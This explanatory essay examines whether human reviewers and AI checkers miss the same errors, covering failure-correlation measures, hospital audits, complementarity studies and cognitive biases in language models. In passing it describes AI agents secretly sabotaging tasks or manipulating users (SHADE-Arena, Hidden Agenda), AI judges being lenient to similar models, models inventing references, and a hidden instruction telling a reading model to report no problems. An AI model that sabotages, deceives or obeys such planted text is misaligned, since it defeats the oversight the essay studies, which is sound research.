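Small changes in what each checker sees can greatly affect how often they make the same mistake. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) describes a model that interprets clinical photographs with help from a tool that retrieves evidence about them. When the tool searched first with a cropped part of the photograph, the model and the tool agreed on a wrong answer in 71% of the faulty cases, so comparing their answers could have exposed at most 29% of those faults. When the tool searched with the full photograph,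 that maximum rose to 57%. Accuracy on clean images was almost identical in the two versions, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. Both checkers were machines, so the result is only an analogy for human review.

### Measuring shared failure

Ghanem's measure is the *coincident-failure ratio*, written ρ. He defines it for an AI that writes software and a checker that looks for flaws in it. For an AI defender and a human reviewer, the equivalent is

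ρ = P(both miss) / (P(AI misses) × P(human misses))

A ratio of 1 means the two are independent. Above 1, they miss the same threats more often than chance would predict, and below 1 each tends to cover for the other. The ratio also determines the conditional catch rate:

conditional catch rate = 1 − ρ × P(human misses)

A reviewer who misses 30% of all threats would catch 70% of the AI's misses if the ratio ρ were 1, 40% if it were 2, and none if it were about 3.3.

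Ghanem proposes estimating the ratio with a *probe set*, which mixes items that have known flaws with similar items that have none. Some flaws come from the AI under test and others are planted independently. He wants a separate ratio for each kind of flaw, since a checker might be independent of the AI on memory errors but not on mistakes about who may access what. An organisation would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the model.

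*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models, all now outdated, on 2,133 written cases. Each model left the correct diagnosis off its list in between 34% and 54% of cases. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of the cases a given model missed, compared with 51% of all cases. From these figures, we calculate that physicians missed the diagnosis about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often when the model had missed it as they did overall, even though they hadn't seen the models' answers.

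### Why the check need not be human

One objection is that people share a substrate too. They read the same textbooks and copy the same habits, and Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes without conferring. Ghanem replies that people don't have to be independent of one another, because what matters is how much the reviewer's hard cases overlap with the AI's. He gives two reasons to expect less overlap between a person and a model than between two models. First, images altered to fool a classifier mislead people only when they have very little time to look, and even then much less than they mislead the classifier. Second, attackers who disguise malware to get it past a classifier have to preserve its harmful function, which a human analyst can inspect.

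Both of Ghanem's examples involve attacks designed to fool machines, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary flaws or about attackers who also try to fool the reviewer. Ghanem himself calls the assumption that people are naturally independent the "weakest element of the conventional case for oversight".

He also concedes that his argument requires an independent check, but not necessarily a human one. Where a program analyser or a mathematical proof covers the flaw, he would prefer it to another language model and would let the AI act with less supervision. But these tools cover only some flaws.

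That leaves three functions for people. The first is deciding what the system should do. Every automated check compares the system with a stated requirement, so it will miss any harm the requirement permits. Ghanem claims that the people the system serves are entitled to set its requirements, not that they judge them infallibly. Second, people must answer for the system, because current governance rules place responsibility on a person or organisation, though he grants that a jurisdiction could arrange this differently. Third, someone must be able to halt the system from outside, since an attacker who has compromised the underlying model may have compromised every check that runs on it. A separate watchdog program could trigger the halt, but a person would have to decide when to trust it.

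None of these functions requires a person to approve each action. Ghanem would vary human involvement according to how harmful and reversible an action is, how quickly the system must act, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could influence the decision. The table shows how he applies this to some common security tasks.

| Task | What people do |
|---|---|
| Ranking alerts | Audit the rankings for drift |
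| Blocking a source of traffic, with automatic expiry | Set limits in advance, keep a veto and audit a sample afterwards |
| Changing code that controls access | Review each change before seeing the AI's reasoning |
| Retraining a detection model on new data | Decide whether to do it at all |

This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but sampling catches few misses directly. In the first section's example, the AI missed 100 threats, so a random 5% of the items it passed would contain about five of them. Ghanem still predicts that, when there are many actions to review, auditing a sample will have a higher effective catch rate than asking people to approve every action. For missed threats, that would be true only if hurried reviewers caught almost nothing, or if each miss found in an audit led to a fix that prevented many more.

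Ghanem would also check that the remaining reviewers are doing their job. If the AI is known to make errors and a reviewer never overrides it, he concludes that the reviewer isn't really reviewing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only look like control, and recommends tracking the quality of overrides and whether reviewers could change outcomes. Ghanem's more direct test is to plant known faults among a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many the reviewer catches.

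### The paired-error audit

Amoei and colleagues turn the same idea into a test that a hospital would run before adopting a language model. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then gives the same information to a locked version of the model, which won't change during the audit, and scores both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance.

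The hospital sorts the cases into a four-way table like the one in the first section. It reports the counts separately for different kinds of case, along with the correlation between the two sets of errors. It then repeats the audit with clinicians using the model, because the first round doesn't measure how the model's answers affect them.

Their worked example has 1,000 cases. The figures are invented.

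| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| **Total** | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5%, or 0.71%, of cases. The observed figure is 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as high.

Before starting, the hospital decides how much overlap it will accept. Amoei and colleagues suggest a limit of 1.2 times the rate expected under independence, with a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm. In the example, the pair fails because the entire 95% confidence interval for shared errors, 0.9% to 2.5%, is above the limit of about 0.86%. If the interval had included the limit, the hospital would have needed more cases or had to restrict the model to a narrower use.

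The audit continues after adoption. Clinicians would still judge every case before seeing the model's answer, and an independent second clinician would settle disagreements. The hospital would keep recounting shared errors to detect what Amoei and colleagues call *complementarity drift*, which can happen when a model becomes more accurate on average but its remaining errors move towards the cases that clinicians also get wrong, or when clinicians gradually learn to defer to the model. Any major update to the model would require a new audit.

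### Can anyone run the audit?

Sample size is a serious problem because most hospitals would be unable to show that a pair's errors are independent, even when they are. Amoei and colleagues calculate that, at the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. In 1,000 cases, chance alone would produce about seven shared errors, but the whole confidence interval falls below the limit only if the hospital finds two or fewer.

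Rare threats require even more items. If one item in 100 is a threat, as in the first section's example, finding 1,000 naturally occurring threats means establishing the truth about 100,000 items, and finding 20,000 means doing so for two million.

The audit needs some way of knowing the truth besides the checkers' own reports, such as a later biopsy or an investigation after a breach. In the correlated case from the first section, the AI and the person both reported 670 threats, the AI alone reported another 230 and the person alone another 30. Someone who assumed independence would estimate that both had missed about 10 threats (230 × 30 / 670), but the true number was 70.

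Planting threats solves part of this problem, because whoever plants them knows which cases are threats and can plant as many as needed. But reviewers may behave differently when threats are common. Strigini and colleagues raised this concern about trials of mammography tools, where the proportion of cancers is far higher than the under 1% found in screening. The mix of easy and difficult threats matters too. In their invented example, the tool misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. Readers then miss 18% of the easy cancers the tool missed and 90% of the difficult ones. In a hypothetical trial where 20% of the cancers are difficult, readers catch about 39% of the tool's misses. In a hypothetical clinic where only 10% are difficult, the same readers using the same tool catch about 54%. A hospital can correct for the mix by measuring each type separately, but that doesn't correct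 for any change in how readers behave.

Attackers also make reviewers harder to test, because they can choose threats unlike the planted ones. Ghanem warns that someone who learns which threats are planted can design attacks around them, so he would keep the set secret and change it regularly. An organisation could also add threats from real incidents. Neither measure would test reviewers against a kind of attack that nobody on the defending side has thought of.

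The ratio can also misrepresent a reviewer's value. In Amoei and colleagues' example, the pair fails the overlap test, yet the clinicians correctly judge 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong (80%). A reviewer who misses 85% of all threats, including every one the AI missed, adds no detections but has a ratio of 1.18, below the suggested limit of 1.2. The ratio needs to be reported with the conditional catch rate.

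This criticism also suggests the best reply to the sample-size problem, which is that an organisation can decide whether a human reviewer is worth having without proving that errors are independent. With 60 of 75 errors caught, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is roughly 70% to 87%. An audit of 1,000 cases is therefore too small to establish independence but large enough to show that these clinicians would catch most of the model's errors when working unaided.

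Strigini and colleagues point out that shared failures alone don't show whether readers are following the tool or find the same cases hard. Hiding the tool's output would help only if they are following it. Amoei and colleagues' two rounds can help separate these causes. Overlap in the unaided round can't come from seeing the model's answer, and an increase in the second round suggests that the answer is influencing clinicians.

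This view is still largely a proposal. Ghanem reports no new experiment, and Amoei and colleagues know of no published four-way count for unaided clinicians and a locked language model on a deploying hospital's own cases. Zöller and colleagues' data don't fill that gap because they come from written cases on an online platform. Ghanem predicts a higher ratio when reviewers see the machine's verdict before recording their own, and would consider that prediction refuted if the order made no measurable difference. He has only indirect support for it, including an experiment in which people relied less on an AI when they had to answer first.

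## Do people and models fail on the same items when they work apart?

Hiding the AI's verdict won't help reviewers who would have made the same mistakes on their own, so the benefit depends on how often people and models fail on the same items when they work apart.

### A count across eight kinds of task

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports such a count. Its researchers collected 1,886 items from nine existing sources, ranging from web searches and reading comprehension to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. They also recruited 420 people through Prolific who had experience checking AI output but no specialist training. The human answer to each item was the majority vote of up to three people.

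The researchers set aside one source because the AI got 98.3% of its items right. They used 40% of the remaining items to tune their methods and tested the methods on the other 952. The last column of the table is our own calculation of how many of the AI's errors people would have got right if human and AI errors had been independent within each source.

| Source | Items | People right | AI right | AI's errors | Errors people would correct if independent |
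|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (web facts) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 24 | 17 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 35 | 21 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 89 | 26 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 28 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 71 | 9 |
| Hidden Agenda (manipulation) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 11 | 9 |
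| SHADE-Arena (sabotage) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 27 | 11 |
| Web of Lies (false claims) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 11 | 8 |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 296 | 114 |

The 29% catch rate mentioned earlier is the number of items that only people got right (about 85, or 8.9%) divided by the AI's 296 errors. It is far below people's overall accuracy of 49.9%. The calculation assumes that the 8.9% refers to the same 952 items, which fits the counts given for individual sources. If it covered all 1,886 items, the rate would be about 34%, and the conclusion would be much the same.

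Some of this overlap comes from mixing easy and hard sources. Nearly a quarter of the AI's errors were on Humanity's Last Exam, where people also did very badly. If people's errors had been unrelated to the AI's across the whole set, people would have corrected about 148 of the AI's 296 errors. If the errors had been unrelated within each source, people would have corrected 114. They actually corrected 85. So roughly half of the shortfall comes from differences in difficulty between sources, and the rest comes from differences between items within a source. An organisation whose AI defender does one narrow job would avoid the overlap caused by mixing sources, but would still have the overlap on harder items within that job.

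### Why combining the answers gained so little

Someone who always chose correctly between the human and AI answers would have been right on 77.8% of the items. The best method the researchers tried was right on 69.3%, about four items more than the AI alone, at 68.9%. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could be zero.

The simplest method used a threshold for the AI's confidence, as Jain and colleagues had done, and others also used the people's confidence. All of the methods kept the AI's answer on roughly 93% to 99% of items.

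The AI's confidence helped distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. This can be scored by how often a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless signal scores 0.50 and a perfect one scores 1. The best method scored 0.81 on 191 items from all eight sources. But handing low-confidence items to people helps only if people are more likely than the AI to get them right. On the 122 test items that the researchers had selected for low AI confidence, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the human vote 35.2%, so handing these items to people would have slightly lowered accuracy.

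On the three deception sources, all 39 ways of estimating confidence scored about 0.50. On SHADE-Arena, the AI remained confident even though it was wrong about 40% of the time. Confidence therefore failed to predict the AI's errors on the items where, according to the paper's appendix, human and AI errors overlapped least.

### The deception items

In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does an ordinary office task and may secretly do a harmful one too. People and GPT-5-mini disagreed on about 60% of the transcripts. Given the accuracy of each, people must have been right on about half of the 27 transcripts that GPT-5-mini got wrong, which is better than their overall accuracy of 42.2%.

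The researchers saw that when people and the AI disagreed, people tended to notice misconduct that resembled everyday fraud, such as manipulating social media, while the AI tended to notice wrong amounts in routine transactions. In Hidden Agenda, where an AI tutor tries to get a user to do something unsafe, people caught social manipulation and the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. If these patterns hold, an organisation could assign people and AI to different kinds of threat.

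However, low overlap isn't necessarily a sign of skill. Participants only had to say whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious, so a coin toss would also have been right on about half of the AI's SHADE-Arena errors. Someone who called every transcript suspicious would have been right about two-thirds of the time, because 71 of the 106 transcripts involved sabotage. Neither the people nor the AI did that well. If one tended to call transcripts suspicious and the other tended to call them honest, their errors would fall on different transcripts even if neither could tell sabotage from honest work. The Hidden Agenda result is more encouraging because people were right 83.3% of the time, but the AI made only 11 errors there.

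The researchers also tried having the AI split each item into smaller questions, answer those it was confident about and pass the rest to people. On the 17 low-confidence deception items in the test set, the human vote was right nine times without this help, but the final answer was wrong every time with it. In one case, the AI divided a conversation containing a malicious link into ten questions about gardening. None of the questions was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so the reviewers could not report it.

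### Showing people the AI's two best answers

Another 46 participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before answering the low-confidence items. The figures below are for individual participants, not majority votes.

| | Where the AI was right (46 items) | Where the AI was wrong (76 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| With the AI's two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |

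Before anyone saw a suggestion, people were less than half as likely to be right on items the AI got wrong as on items it got right (first row). The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but the 5.3-point gain where it was wrong was not statistically significant.

The researchers attribute this difference to over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, participants still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right 22.0% of the time when they did so, compared with 28.9% when they rejected the suggestions. But those who rejected them may simply have known more. Sometimes the AI's second answer was correct, but participants tended to fixate on the first.

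This is milder than what Jain and colleagues found, where showing raters the AI's full reasoning and verdicts made them worse at correcting its errors. Here, the suggestions left people about as bad at correcting errors as before, but that average combines changes in both directions. Among the items where neither suggestion was correct, the researchers found 18 on which the human vote was right anyway and 15 on which people had been right without the suggestions but were wrong with them.

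### Different cases or different wrong answers

Physicians might catch more than lay participants do, because they know far more about their subject than lay participants know about graduate science. Zöller and colleagues combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models. They first translated every diagnosis into a standard medical vocabulary so that different names for the same disease would match. They then scored each diagnosis by dividing the weight of its source by its position on the list. They set the weights according to how accurate the physicians and each model had been on a separate set of cases.

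Suppose a physician's answers have a weight of 1 and a model's have a weight of 1.2. The physician lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the model lists the clot first. Pneumonia earns 1 point. The clot earns 0.5 points from the physician and 1.2 from the model, so it ranks first with 1.7 points.

The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding one physician's list improved the result. For a group of physicians, adding one of the two best models helped more than adding another physician. Groups of five physicians caught more of the models' misses than individual physicians did. These groups listed the correct diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases a given model missed, compared with 78% of all cases.

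Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians and models making different kinds of errors. Models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. But errors can differ either because two checkers fail on different cases or because they fail on the same case and give different wrong answers. The second kind of difference is useful when there are tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, because wrong answers are spread across many diagnoses while correct answers agree. It also produces a visible disagreement that someone can investigate.

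An AI defender and a reviewer who decide only whether an item is a threat can't benefit in this second way. The only way to miss a threat is to not flag it, so when both miss the same threat, they give the same wrong answer. The improvement in diagnosis is therefore probably larger than the same amount of overlap would allow in threat detection. Zöller and colleagues also regard their gains as an upper bound for clinical practice, because the platform's editors may have chosen cases for educational value and left out very common and very rare ones.

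### How much correlation a weaker checker can afford

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how different a weaker checker's errors must be to improve a combined judgement. In their model, each checker has an internal score for every possible answer and chooses the one with the highest score, apart from some randomness in people's choices. Let d be the distance between a checker's average scores for right and wrong answers, measured in units of the scores' spread. If ρ is the correlation between the person's scores and the AI's, the best possible combination has

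d² = (d_AI² + d_person² − 2ρ × d_AI × d_person) / (1 − ρ²)

If the AI is the better judge, the person adds nothing when ρ = d_person / d_AI. For a question with two possible answers, an AI that is right 90% of the time has a d of about 1.81, and a person who is right 70% of the time has a d of about 0.74. The person therefore stops helping at a correlation of about 0.41. We calculated the table from this formula for an AI that is 90% accurate.

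| Person's accuracy alone | Combined accuracy if ρ = 0 | Combined accuracy if ρ = 0.2 | Correlation at which the person adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.7% | 92.1% | 0.66 |
| 70% | 91.7% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 60% | 90.4% | 90.0% | 0.20 |

Even with no correlation, a person who is 20 points less accurate than the AI adds less than two points. Above the correlation in the last column, the formula allows small gains again, because someone who knew the correlation exactly could use the person's scores to cancel noise they share with the AI's scores, though few organisations would know it that precisely.

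Steyvers and colleagues then measured the correlations by showing 145 people and five image-recognition networks the same distorted photographs of things like bears, boats and ovens. The correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A network's judgements were therefore more independent of a person's than of another network's. But 0.4 is roughly the point at which our 70% accurate person would stop helping a 90% accurate AI.

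They also set a stricter test, in which a person and a network together had to beat both two people and two networks. Using the correlations from their predictions (0.33 for the mixed pair and 0.71 for two networks), we calculate that a person working with a 90% accurate AI on a two-answer question would have to be about 82% accurate to be more useful than a second, equally accurate AI. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that mixed pairs did better only when the person and the network performed at similar levels.

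This limit applies to accuracy but not to detection. If an organisation acts on every threat that either checker reports, even a weak reviewer can add detections, as in the first section's example, but the organisation also gets more false alarms.

### Models that make the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models improve. This was one argument for human review.

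Two accurate models will agree on most questions whatever their errors look like, so high agreement alone doesn't show that they fail on the same items. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore count only agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce, as a share of the maximum possible excess. If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, they would score (91 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer and treats different wrong answers as disagreement.

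Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. An AI defender that checks the work of a similar AI may therefore be too lenient.

These results are a reason to expect less of a second AI at catching errors, but not to expect more of a person, because the models' remaining errors could also be shifting towards the items that people find hard.

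### How far these counts carry

The table compares how often people were right overall with how often they were right when an AI was wrong. In every row, people gave their answers without seeing the AI's.

| Who answered | Right overall | Right where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lay majority votes, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 49.9% | about 29% |
| Lay committees of three, Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 36.7% |
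| Individual physicians, Zöller and colleagues | 51% | 30% to 38% |
| Groups of five physicians, Zöller and colleagues | 78% | 55% to 65% |

People were always less accurate on the items the AI got wrong, but they kept between about 57% and 83% of their usual accuracy. The errors overlap too much to estimate how often both fail by multiplying the two error rates, but not enough to make human review useless. The physicians' rows count only misses, while the lay rows also include false alarms.

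The overlap may be smaller with professional reviewers than with these lay participants. Hardly any of the participants could have corrected an error in organic chemistry, whatever its cause. In the GPT-5-mini study they could also use other AI tools, though not exclusively, so some may have copied a chatbot's mistakes. But the physicians also did worse on the cases that models missed, so expertise doesn't remove the overlap. Breast screening, where specialists read real scans, is a closer test of professional review.

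Using a small model probably biases the results the other way. GPT-5-mini got almost a third of the items wrong, including some web questions that anyone could have looked up. All 12 of its FACTS Search errors that people corrected were on simple questions of this sort. A stronger model would make fewer such mistakes, so people would have fewer easy ones to catch.

García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared stronger models, versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, with the candidates who sat Spain's 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Across 828 questions, the correlation between how hard a question was for candidates and how hard it was for the models was 0.40. A simulation in which the models were simply better candidates, with the same questions being hard for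 everyone, predicted 0.63. This suggests that the questions that were hard for the models were somewhat different from those that were hard for people.

Even so, the models' errors were concentrated where people were weak. The candidates' most popular answer was wrong on 147 questions, and on average 24.4% of candidates got these questions right. They made up 18% of all questions but about 54% of the models' errors. None of the questions had at least 80% of candidates right and most of the models wrong. García-Hidalgo and colleagues caution that this could be because the models made so few errors. But the models answered the nursing and pharmacy questions without the pictures that went with them, which should have produced some errors that candidates could easily correct.

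## Which human errors language models repeat, and which errors are their own

People and models may fail on the same items because those items are hard for anyone, or because the models learned people's mistakes from human-written text. In the second case, an AI defender and its human reviewers could miss the same threats, even ones that are easy to spot once someone knows what to look for.

### How a model could learn people's mistakes

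In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, note that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of wording. If most people who write about a subject make the same mistake, a model may learn it. Developers then finetune the model on examples of good answers, and usually on people's ratings of its own answers. Raters who don't notice the mistake may reward it.

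Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether pretraining or finetuning affects a model's biases more. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example instructions. They ran each combination three times, because randomness in training also affects biases. They then measured 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025). One is *anchoring*, in which the first number or impression sways later judgments. The test asks a model what share to allocate to some purpose, with or without first asking whether it intends to allocate more than 74%.

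Pretraining clearly affected the models' biases more than the finetuning data did. Models mostly shared biases with others built on the same pretrained model, rather than with others finetuned on the same instructions. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping the models by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instructions and 0.014 for random groups, so even the best grouping was loose.

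An experiment by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* seems to contradict this. They compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no" in the chatbot version, but not in the pretrained version (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

The two results can both be right. On the three biases that Itzhak and colleagues examined most closely, their pretrained models also scored close to zero, and large biases appeared only after finetuning. But when the researchers swapped the instructions used for finetuning, most models' biases still pointed in the direction associated with their pretraining. Pretraining may therefore determine which biases a model is prone to, and finetuning may determine how strongly it shows them.

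Neither experiment isolates the effect of human raters. Itzhak and colleagues tested only training on example instructions, using models that are small and old by today's standards. Cheung and colleagues compared models that had gone through the whole chatbot training process with models that had gone through none of it. Finetuning can also make models less like people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes research that found raw pretrained models better at imitating people than the assistants built from them.

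### Believable conclusions

The best-documented human error that language models repeat is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Suppose all students read, and some people who read write essays. People often conclude that some students write essays, although this doesn't follow. If we replace the essay writers with professors, the argument has the same form, but people are much less likely to accept that some students are professors.

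Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new problems of this kind to people and to models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both were more accurate when the logical answer was also the believable one. Even after the researchers accounted for believability, the individual arguments that people found harder tended to be harder for models too.

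A strong bias makes someone a poor checker whether or not the AI shares it. In an older experiment that Lampinen and colleagues describe, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. At that rate, they would catch only about one in ten of a model's errors on such arguments, even if their own mistakes were otherwise unrelated to the model's.

Newer models vary widely. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 of them and found the bias in 12. The table shows the accuracy of five.

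| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |

The bias has almost disappeared in the best of these models, at least on short puzzles with a definite answer, but researchers still consider it a problem. A 2026 competition, described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), scored systems partly on how little believability affected their answers.

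Confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to an existing belief, is a related error that may matter more for detection. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence counts against it, and found statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly identified the new evidence as weakening the conclusion but still endorsed the conclusion. An AI defender with this flaw could record a suspicious sign and still clear the item. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in one model, Qwen3-32B.

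### Framing and the preference for doing nothing

People also choose differently when the same options are worded differently, an effect psychologists call *framing*. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a classic pair of questions. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

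Bini and colleagues gave models six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, such as how likely something is. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so on only one. But newer models gave fewer typical human answers to the belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings made the models' preferences more human, but they didn't test this.

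These models are at least two generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The distinction between belief and preference is still useful for oversight. Whether an item is a threat is a question of belief, and models seem to be making fewer human-like errors on such questions. But people and models may have similar biases about how much risk to accept before raising an alarm, which is a question of preference.

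One such preference is *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Dolan reports that Cheung and colleagues gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias toward inaction in 13 models using 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer and a friend can end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will act only if told to. In the second, the friend will act unless told to stop. Silence leaves the deer suffering in the first version and ends its suffering in the second, so a model that chooses silence for the driver in both is favoring inaction rather than a particular outcome for the deer.

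Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose inaction in both versions of a scenario in 17.9% of pairs, Grok 4.3 in 11.9% and GLM-4.6 in 25.2%. These scenarios were selected because they were contentious, and Claude's rate on a random sample was 8.3%. Larger models were less biased than smaller ones in the same family. In the Llama 3.1 family, the rate fell from 49.1% to 11.0% as model size increased. Some models also erred in the opposite direction, and Grok 4.3 chose to intervene in both versions in 14.7% of pairs. Lee and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't tell whether newer models are still more biased than people are.

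One result suggests that omission bias works differently in models than in people. Psychologists sometimes advise people to argue against their first answer before settling on one. When eight models did this, their average rate of omission bias rose from 30% to 40%. Step-by-step reasoning before answering cut it to 14%, although models then intervened more often in both versions.

An AI defender and its reviewer usually leave an item alone by default and must act to raise an alarm. If omission bias carries over from moral dilemmas to security work, which these experiments didn't test, both may stay silent about doubtful items.

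### Habits learned from human code

Insecure code is a more direct case of models learning errors from people. Ghanem cites a study in which Pearce and colleagues asked GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to write programs in situations where dangerous flaws are common. About 40% of the programs contained exploitable vulnerabilities. Ghanem attributes this to training on public code, which contains the same flaws.

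A reviewer who learned to program from similar examples may see nothing unusual in such code. In another experiment that Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. But they had the assistant's help throughout, so we don't know how many of the flaws they would have noticed in someone else's program. A security reviewer would probably recognise many of them, having been trained to distrust common but unsafe habits.

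### Mistakes that people rarely make

Other errors come from changes to the input that would mean little or nothing to a person. Ullah and colleagues, whom Ghanem cites, asked GPT-4 whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Trivial renaming changed its answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. Amoei and colleagues cite similar problems in medicine. Models' accuracy shifted when researchers reordered clinical facts, and repeated runs on identical information gave inconsistent answers.

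*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". People are known to agree too readily in surveys, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no", even where "no" meant agreement. Wording also affects people's answers, but less. *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* (2025) reports that in experiments by Cheung and colleagues, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

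More recent models still show this bias. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models more than 1.3 million times, varying the wording, order and labels but never the decision. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a course of action 91 percentage points less often when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost consistent on this test, but with neutral labels such as A and B, it favoured by 42 percentage points whichever option affirmed the question. A model that favours affirming the question could miss more dangerous files if asked "Is this file safe?" than if asked "Is this file dangerous?"

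Reasoning shrank the largest of these effects but did not remove all of them. Huang also found that wording mattered most when a model was close to undecided, and hardly at all when it clearly favoured one side. These errors should therefore fall mainly on items that are borderline for the model. Some of those items may be borderline for a person too, but a person has no reason to be misled by the same label.

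Attackers can exploit ways that models react and people don't. An attacker can hide an instruction in a document or a code comment, telling any model that reads it to report no problems. A human reviewer may not see the hidden text, but would be unlikely to obey it if they did. The altered images described earlier, which are made to fool a classifier, work similarly.

An error that people rarely make can still be hard for them to notice. Amoei and colleagues cite research showing that ChatGPT invented references in medical writing, and point out that an invented reference looks much like a real one. A reviewer who reads an AI's incident report may likewise accept a log entry that doesn't exist, unless they check the log itself.

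### The same bias can strike different cases

Clinicians fixate on first impressions, an error called anchoring. Amoei and colleagues cite a study in which a language model also anchored in clinical decisions, and they suggest that the content and order of the prompt caused the model's error. A clinician's first impression may come from somewhere else, such as a similar patient seen the day before, so clinicians and models won't necessarily make this error with the same patients.

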